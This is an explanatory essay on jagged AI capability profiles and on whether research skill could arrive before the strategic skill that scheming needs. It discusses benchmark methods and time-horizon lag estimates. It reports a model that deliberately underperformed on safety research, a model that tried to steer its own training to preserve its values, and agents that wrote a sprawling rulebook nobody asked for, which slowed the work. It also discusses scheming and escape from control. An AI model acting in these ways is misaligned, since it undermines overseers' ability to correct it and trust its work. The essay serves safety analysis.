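# Jagged AI capabilities and whether research skill can arrive before strategic skill

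## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have jagged capability profiles, meaning that they are far better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard. Models have advanced very fast in coding, mathematics and experimental work, and they may become excellent at these well before they can form a coherent long-range strategy and carry it out. The order matters to AI safety because deliberate, sustained deception by an AI would seem to require strategic skill as well as technical ability.

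*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) illustrates the unevenness with a set of trials from November 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, gave hard and varied jobs to Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from Anthropic. One job was to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour each key and read input from the knob and joystick, and wrote six games. It all worked on the first try.

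Mollick also asked the model for a website that would recreate, in a fun and engaging way, a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but he found the first version, a fifteen-week course site with tests, joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. The site's explanations of rhythm and word choice were confident but ignored what Auden had said about the poems. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick complained, but it caught none of them by itself. Mollick is unsure whether this shows a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted.

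### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose connections have adjustable strengths. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, had about 175 billion of these strengths. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains the first stage of training, called pretraining, with an unfinished sentence, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. "Deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate training program then adjusts the connections to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous collection of web pages, books and transcripts.

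Pretraining produces a model that continues text much as people would but does not yet answer questions well or finish a job. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters may score answers by picking the best of several. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check, such as a test that a program passes or fails. Developers call this a verifiable reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained with such rewards on mathematics and code puzzles spontaneously learned to split problems into intermediate calculations.

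A language model only produces text. It acts as an agent when other software carries out that text as instructions (run this program, open that page) and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next step. This loop can run for a long time and across many copies of the model. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章*, reports that an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 sub-agents worked on it for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop.

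### Research, strategy and scheming

Research skill is the ability to write code, prove results, and design, run and analyse experiments. A gardener uses research skill on a small scale when testing a fertiliser by planting two matched beds, treating one and weighing both harvests.

Research judgment is the part of research that chooses problems, spots what matters and decides when to stop, usually without quick feedback. The gardener uses it to realise that the fertiliser hardly matters because the beds get no sun. Mollick found Fable 5.2 weakest at this kind of judgment. The model wrote him a paper in his own field that, on first reading, exceeded what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. It then responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and deleting nothing, until the paper reached 182 pages, as 新智元 recounts.

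Strategic skill is the ability to pursue a goal over a long period, revising the plan as conditions change and other agents respond, without losing sight of the goal. Suppose the gardener aims to live off the plot within five years. A drought comes, the rent goes up and a rival stall cuts its prices, but the gardener changes crops and customers and still ends up making a living. Writing a good plan is only a small part of this. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and wrote a proposal that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the trial before finding out whether the model could run the business, so the trial shows that the model can write a plan but doesn't test its strategic skill.

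The joyless website is also poor evidence about strategy, because dull design is a failure of taste, and people can plan well without good taste. Another of Mollick's projects, in which teams of agents built several hundred small 3D worlds, is a better candidate. When he told the agents to stop building and polish what they had, they wrote a rulebook that nobody had requested. It grew in twelve days to 204 sections and about 87,500 words. Getting one world through the reviews eventually took roughly a day. Each rule addressed a real problem, but together the rules got in the way of making the worlds better, as Mollick wanted. He accepts part of the blame, since "polish" was a vague instruction.

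An AI is scheming when it deliberately hides its goals from its developers in order to gain or keep the power to pursue them later. A human equivalent is a farm manager who wants the farm for himself, works faultlessly while the owner is checking, and waits to take it until he controls the accounts and the keys. Not all lying or cheating is scheming. A model that fakes a test result to get a better score has deceived someone, but it may have no long-term goal to protect.

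Parts of the pattern have already appeared. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, N8 Programs (2026) lists several "sparks of scheming" in current models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research, and Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. N8 Programs does not count these as scheming proper, because the elements are not coherent enough or not insidious enough.

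### The ordering claim

The ordering claim is that models become able to do transformative research before they have the strategic skill that scheming requires. "Transformative" here means good enough to change the pace of a whole field, well beyond help with individual tasks. If the claim holds, there is a period in which AI can do very valuable research but cannot yet scheme competently. Developers could use that period to have AI work on the safety of later, more capable systems, with less reason to fear that the work is quietly sabotaged. How much they gain depends on how long the period lasts, and they would gain little from a few weeks.

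*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026), another LessWrong post, makes a similar argument. Conceptual reasoning here means roughly the philosophy-like thinking that people need when they can neither run an experiment nor write a proof. The post argues that current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals depart from what their developers intended, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps this from turning into scheming. On this view, training AIs to be better at conceptual reasoning would bring coherent misaligned agents sooner and leave people less time to extract useful narrow work. The post responds to an earlier one that supports this training on the grounds that it should speed up safety research more than it speeds up scheming.

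Conceptual reasoning is closer to research judgment than to strategic skill, so williawa's argument is related to the ordering claim but does not quite establish it. The disagreement does expose a difficulty. If the most valuable safety research depends on judgment and conceptual reasoning, and these also make scheming possible, then the research that would make the period valuable arrives at about the time the period ends. The ordering claim is much easier to defend for code, proofs and experiments than for research as a whole.

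Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, make a more cautious version of the safety argument in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They suggest that a very jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out complex plans across several domains without human help, and is therefore arguably less likely to escape human control. They also describe the opposite worry, that a system could have superhuman ability in a narrow field but too little common sense to operate safely. They test neither idea and ask for empirical work on both.

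Brad Taylor takes the worry further in *Misguided power-seeking* (2026), imagining a model that is very good at hacking but very bad at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. Such a model might successfully carry out dangerous steps in a bid for power that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from competent power-seeking. If that is right, the period predicted by the ordering claim would be unsafe even without skilled scheming.

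Nobody has the data to settle these arguments yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, including the ability to tell a test from real use, but finds the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford first attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The pure reasoning programs performed about as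 well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had a billion years to refine seeing and moving, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because humans have not yet mastered it. This explanation can support either research skill or strategic skill arriving first. Judging what other creatures intend is ancient and mathematics is recent, which suggests that machines should get mathematics first. But planning over years and across whole institutions looks about as recent as mathematics, so machines might learn that first instead.

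The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it and argues that it seems true because of which tasks AI researchers discuss. They leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they find neither sort interesting. The remaining tasks are bound to show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until performance improved sharply around 2012 and people stopped citing it. The same objection applies to any list of things that models are good and bad at, since somebody chose what went on the list.

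The word "jagged" entered the discussion through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. About half developed new product ideas, and the rest worked on a business case whose answer depended on reconciling spreadsheet figures with clues in interview notes. The paper uses the phrase "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem about equally difficult can fall on either side of what the AI can do.

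Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports the figures from the version of the study that a journal published in March 2026. On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 were about 25% faster, and graders rated their output about 32% higher. On the business case, 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short briefing on how to prompt it. The study measured people using a model, not the model alone, and the researchers had picked the business case because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it. The results show that such gaps exist, but not how common they are or where they usually lie.

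Karpathy gave the idea its other common name on 25 July 2024, when he posted about "jagged intelligence" in models that solve complex mathematics problems but give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, replied with a link to the study within three minutes, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have come across the phrase before. The meaning has since shifted. In 2024 the typical example was a silly arithmetic mistake. In November 2026, Mollick's view is that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or made-up facts, which makes it harder to describe.

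### Uneven now, uneven in this direction, uneven for how long

Discussions of jaggedness tend to treat three questions as one: whether models' abilities are uneven now, whether they are uneven in a way that would let research skill arrive before strategic skill, and whether they will stay uneven.

Few people dispute that AI capabilities are currently uneven, provided "uneven" means "unlike people". Morris and colleagues stress this condition. No person is equally good at everything, so they call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses resemble human ones, and they propose a jaggedness index to express the remaining spread as one number.

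A measure of spread, however, doesn't show which abilities are strong and which are weak. A model that was excellent at strategy but could not code would be just as jagged as one with the reverse profile. The ordering claim requires high research skill and low strategic skill, so evidence for it has to come from tests of those two abilities. Helen Toner's talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* offers one reason to expect this pattern. Training has a good signal to work with in mathematics and code, she argues, but in business strategy nobody has a good way to tell now what will work years later. That argument is about how training works, so it can't replace tests of the abilities themselves.

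Toner thinks the unevenness may last, though she adds that AI could still overtake people at most or all things eventually. Morris and colleagues expect it to last, but they allow that it could be a temporary feature of current systems, which a sufficiently advanced system would remove by teaching itself whatever it lacked. The claim that research skill can arrive before strategic skill requires only a delay between the two, which could occur even if every gap eventually closes.

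Toner also reports a common argument that the gaps will close because AI that can automate AI research can use that research to fix whatever it is still bad at. This complicates the claim that research skill can arrive before strategic skill, since automated AI research is among the first things that strong research skill would bring. Even if research skill arrived first, it could be used to improve strategic skill and so shorten the period between the two.

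## How unevenness is measured, and what it says about order

Researchers measure a model's mix of abilities in two main ways. They can compare its scores with people's, which gives the jaggedness index. They can also compare the scores of many models with one another, which usually reveals a single dominant dimension, the general factor. Neither method measures how long one ability lags behind another. Estimating that lag requires a separate calculation, and some of its inputs are still guesses.

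### The jaggedness index

The index begins with a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest three possible lists: the cognitive abilities psychologists test in people, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the jobs people actually give to models. The choice affects the result, and abilities that researchers rarely study are much harder to include. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 conference papers on language models by the abilities they studied. Language meaning and reasoning each featured in more than a fifth of the papers, and planning and decision-making in 13.5%, but six of the fourteen abilities each featured in fewer than 2%. For most abilities, a single sub-skill appeared in at least 90% of the papers on that ability. An index that includes "planning" may therefore test only one narrow kind of planning.

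The next step is to express each score relative to people. For every task, the method subtracts the human mean from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ the human mean and σ the human standard deviation. A model with a z of 1 scores one standard deviation above the human mean, higher than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The comparison group can be ordinary adults or experts.

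The method then clips extreme values, because models are so far beyond people at some tasks that one score could outweigh all the others. Any z above a limit C becomes C, and any z below −C becomes −C. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example, which is close to the 99.9th percentile of people. They admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary.

Finally, the jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all N tasks:

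J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is the mean of the clipped values. J lies between 0 and C. A model scores 0 if it is equally far from the human average on every task, whether it is far better than people or far worse.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids.

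| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

On these figures, Gemini became smoother from one generation to the next because it improved more at puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to show much more. With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the difference between the scores. J here is therefore half the gap between Gemini's scores on one mathematics exam and one puzzle set, and doesn't measure coding, experiments or strategy.

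The tests' ceilings also affect the result. A perfect score gives a z of 2.50 on the mathematics exam but only 1.57 on the puzzles, so even a model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of 15 points in mathematics and had far more room to improve on the puzzles. A better model was therefore likely to look smoother even if its abilities in general had not become more even. The two tests also use different human comparison groups, and the people who sit the AIME are unusually good at mathematics. A comparison with ordinary adults might raise the mathematics z to its limit of 3, which would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's index from 1.50 to about 2.0.

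More tasks and better tests would solve some of these problems, but the index would still not show which ability leads. Swapping Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores, for example, would leave its index at 1.50. Clipping can also hide a lead entirely. If a model were ten standard deviations above people in research and three above them in strategy, its research value would be clipped to 3, the same as its strategy value, and the index would be 0.

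Other measures of evenness have the same limitation. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), for instance, proposes Harmony, which uses entropy to measure how uniformly a model performs across the subjects within one benchmark. The profile, meaning the list of separate z values, is better than any summary of it for comparing research with strategy. But each z value requires a human mean and standard deviation for that task. Mathematics competitions publish these figures, but they would be much harder to collect for running a business through five years of changing conditions.

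### The general factor

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

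Principal component analysis condenses such a table. The analyst first rescales every column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

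The size of the first component follows closely from the correlations. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of the total variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmark scores was 0.79. The formula gives a share of 81%, and Zhu measured 79.4%.

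*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) described about 100 public models using a small number of dimensions. Scores on simpler benchmarks with no agent tasks could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. Later studies find one dominant dimension but differ on how much of the variation it explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama et al., 2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half, in a larger table of scores with more gaps, which Epoch filled with estimates. Krakauer gives 40–60% as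 the typical figure for people.

The number of smaller dimensions is less settled. Zhu's review of the field includes studies that found one, three and eight factors. The results differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when a dimension is large enough to count. Epoch AI found a second component of borderline significance and named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This is a small example of how models with similar general ability can have different profiles.

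It isn't clear why the general factor exists, and Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. The difference matters for the ordering claim because an ability that developers neglect could fall far behind in the contingent world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

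### Why a general factor allows for a lag

A model could become excellent at research long before it is good at strategy, even if there is a strong general factor, meaning that one number predicts its scores on everything. Correlations measure whether scores move together, and two abilities can move together while one is always behind.

Suppose that four models are released six months apart. They score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a research test, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a strategy test with the same scale. The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, and the first principal component accounts for all of the variation. Yet strategy is 18 months behind research, because the first model scores 40 on research and no model scores 40 on strategy until the fourth.

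Principal component analysis discards this gap at the start, when it rescales each column of scores. Setting the mean to 0 removes the 30-point difference between the tests, and setting the standard deviation to 1 removes differences in how fast scores rise. If the strategy scores had been 10, 11, 12 and 13, the correlation would still be 1, even though the gap would grow with every release. The jaggedness index keeps the gap because it rescales scores against human scores, which stay fixed as the models improve.

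Scores in real benchmark tables show a strong shared upward trend over time. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show inflated correlations, since a model from 2019 does worse than a model from 2025 on almost anything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each of his five benchmarks. When he removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for the size of open models instead of their release date. According to Zhu, that adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

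Zhu's own adjustment for date lowered the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no drop at all. The three studies together suggest that rising scores explain some of the general factor but probably not most of it. Models that are unusually good for their date at one thing also tend to be unusually good at others, which is evidence against the idea that a developer could easily build a brilliant researcher with no other talents. But all models, good or bad for their date, could still be much weaker at strategy than at research.

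The general factor may be weakening. In Krakauer's analysis of a four-benchmark set, the first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the next few months, and 64% once reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The last figure comes from only four models, so Krakauer treats it as suggestive.

A more basic problem is that hardly any of these benchmarks test strategy. Zhu's twelve cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents, following instructions, and paid professional or agentic work. The professional and agentic tests did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. That result is weak evidence about strategic skill, because the tests involve multi-step tasks rather than months of pursuing a goal while rivals respond. Without a measure of strategic skill, the analysis can't detect whether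 that skill lags behind others.

A single score is still useful for many purposes. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one capability score per model that predicted benchmark results well (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). They caution that one number can't describe a model completely, since one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images.

### The contrary finding in ReLE

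*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker correlations. It tested 304 models on questions in Chinese across 22 dimensions, in areas such as medicine, finance, law, reasoning and tool use. The average correlation between dimensions was only 0.26, which the paper reports as an anisotropy index of 0.74 (1 minus the average correlation). By the formula above, if all 22 dimensions were equally correlated at 0.26, the first component would explain about 29% of the variance, far below the shares in the other studies.

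They also checked how much a model's rank depends on how different abilities are weighted. They calculated overall scores three times, once each with extra weight on general language ability, professional subjects, and reasoning. Models shifted by an average of 11.4 places, compared with about 5 when they did the same with older Chinese benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth under one change of weights. The system normally tests each model on a sample of questions to save money, so the team repeated the exercise for 50 models using every question. The average shift was still 10.8 places, which suggests that sampling noise explains little of it.

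The result is a useful warning that the general factor depends on the choice of models and tests, but it is weaker evidence for independent abilities than the index of 0.74 suggests. A shift of 11 places in a field of 304 is less than 4% of the table, which is surprisingly small if the abilities are almost unrelated. Some of the differences also seem to come from format. Models specialised for agent work scored 74.8 on tool use, compared with 62.4 for general commercial models, and the team attributes this mainly to training on the exact format the test requires. The commercial models could often reason better but lost points for wordy answers or for not calling a tool in the specified way.

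Even low correlations wouldn't show that research skill arrives before strategic skill. They would mean that some models are relatively strong in law and others in logic. For research skill to arrive first, strategic skill has to trail in the leading models generally.

### A simple model of order

A lag between research skill and strategic skill is easier to interpret in months than in test points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. A gap of 30 points might be trivial on one test and huge on another. Months don't have this problem, as long as there is a date when models become good enough at research and a date when they become good enough at strategy.

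Time horizons offer a way to define when research skill and strategic skill arrive. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so it describes progress by how long they take to double.

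Suppose that research and strategic horizons both double every d months, and that the strategic horizon is always k times shorter. Research skill is sufficient once the research horizon reaches a threshold H_R, and strategic skill is sufficient for scheming once the strategic horizon reaches a threshold H_S. If the research horizon today is R hours, it reaches H_R after d × log₂(H_R / R) months, because log₂ counts the doublings needed. The strategic horizon starts at R / k, so it reaches H_S after d × log₂(k × H_S / R) months. Subtracting the first from the second gives the lag:

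lag = d × log₂(k × H_S / H_R)

Today's horizon R has dropped out. A positive lag means that research arrives first, and a negative one means that strategy does.

Suppose the doubling time d is 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the roughly four months METR reported for software tasks in 2025. The other values are invented: k is 32, the research threshold is 160 hours (about a month of full-time work) and the strategic threshold is 40 hours. Then k × H_S / H_R is 32 × 40 / 160 = 8, which is three doublings, so strategic skill arrives 10.8 months after research skill. If scheming needs a strategic horizon of only 4 hours, the ratio becomes 0.8 and strategic skill arrives about 1.2 months before research skill, even though the abilities are just as uneven.

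| k | Research threshold | Strategic threshold | When strategy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 160 hours | 40 hours | 10.8 months after research |
| 32 | 160 hours | 4 hours | 1.2 months before research |
| 64 | 160 hours | 40 hours | 14.4 months after research |
| 32 | 1,280 hours | 40 hours | at the same time |

The order therefore depends on the thresholds as much as on the gap in ability. With k at 32 and a research threshold of 160 hours, research skill arrives first only if the strategic threshold is above 5 hours. How much strategic skill scheming needs is unknown. The research threshold is uncertain too, which weakens the claim that research skill arrives first. If transformative research takes projects of 1,280 hours, perhaps because it depends on slow-growing research judgment, the lag disappears, as the last row of the table shows.

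Faster progress also shortens the lag. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, the 10.8-month lag in the first row would shrink to 5.4 months, although models would be just as jagged at every stage.

No one has measured k for strategy, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides a comparable figure for another weak area, computer use. It estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind. The formula gives nearly the same answer, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months each. This is an example of a large and fairly steady lag between abilities that were improving together. The lag may not reflect a difference in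 thinking, however, because inaccurate mouse clicks featured in 75% of the failures that one benchmark's creators examined.

The measurements are also rough. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gives the usual error as a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models that can do most of the available tasks. A factor-of-two error in k moves the lag by one doubling time. In the example, that is 3.6 months, which matters when the lag is under a year.

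If the doubling times differ, k changes every month and today's horizons matter again. Let research double every d_R months and strategy every d_S months, and let k now be the ratio today. The lag becomes

lag = d_S × log₂(k × H_S / R) − d_R × log₂(H_R / R)

Suppose the research horizon today is 20 hours, another invented figure, while k stays at 32 and the thresholds stay at 160 and 40 hours. Research then needs three doublings and strategy needs six. If both double every 3.6 months, the lag is 10.8 months, as before. If strategy takes twice as long to double, the lag grows to 32.4 months. If strategy doubles twice as fast as research, both reach their thresholds together, even though strategy starts far behind. Slower strategic growth can also mean that research arrives first when the strategic threshold is low. With a strategic threshold of 4 hours and a strategic doubling time of 7.2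 months, research arrives about 8.5 months before strategy. With equal doubling times, strategy would arrive slightly before research.

Unequal doubling times are quite plausible. In METR's comparison, they ranged from about three months for competition mathematics to about twenty for Tesla's self-driving software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. His comparison concerns messy real work rather than strategy, but it suggests that a ratio like k need not stay fixed.

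The model also depends on longer strategic tasks being harder for AI, as longer programming tasks are. METR found that the length of a video hardly predicted whether an AI would answer questions about it correctly, and it left those video benchmarks out of its main analysis. If a year-long campaign turns out to be little harder for an AI than a month-long one, strategic skill has no meaningful time horizon and the formula can't be used to predict when it will arrive.

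## What models can do in research, and which parts lag

A research project involves choosing a question, proving results or writing code, running experiments, analysing the output and deciding whether to carry on. In late 2026, models are extremely good at proof, can often finish programming tasks that take people days, and run many of the experiments inside AI companies. They are much weaker at choosing what to do and at judging whether a result is good.

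### Coding and long technical tasks

The best-known measure of coding ability is the time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which gives an unusually slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Each model tries every task six times, using software that lets it run programs. An automatic scorer marks each try as a success or failure, and people review any try that looks like cheating.

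METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability at these tasks, and β shows how much its success rate falls each time task length doubles. The left side is 0 when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) equals α / β.

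Suppose a model has an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6, both invented figures. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. On the curve, its chance of success is 77% for 16-minute tasks and 23% for tasks of a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a reported horizon means little unless the success rate is given with it.

A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts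 only single, coherent pieces of work as tasks, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The time horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

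The horizon's growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. Most of the human times in the new set are estimated rather than measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

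A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's older set of 228 software tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human (t) adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve whose slope could vary. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

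Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and the leading models passed the flat stretch long ago. The finding matters more for the lag between research and strategic skill. If strategic tasks also have a flat stretch, models could cross it in a few months, and a lag that looked long could close suddenly. The data cover only software, so they can't show whether strategic tasks have one.

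Sometimes the length of a job doesn't predict how hard it is for a model. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although higher-priced jobs should take more hours.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the headline result suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared different trend lines on four measures of progress. On METR's horizon, a mathematics index and a general capability index, progress was roughly two to three times faster for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2 that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such a restricted setting, but it had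 only a year of earlier data for comparison. Coding in general may therefore be improving more slowly than the kinds of coding that developers train models on most.

### Proof

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can do research that people couldn't. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer has checked it.

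It is less clear how much judgment the agents supplied. Mathematicians had chosen the problem decades earlier. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people picked the promising route and the agents carried it out, which would be impressive execution. If OpenAI is right, the agents may have found the route themselves, which would also be evidence of good research judgment.

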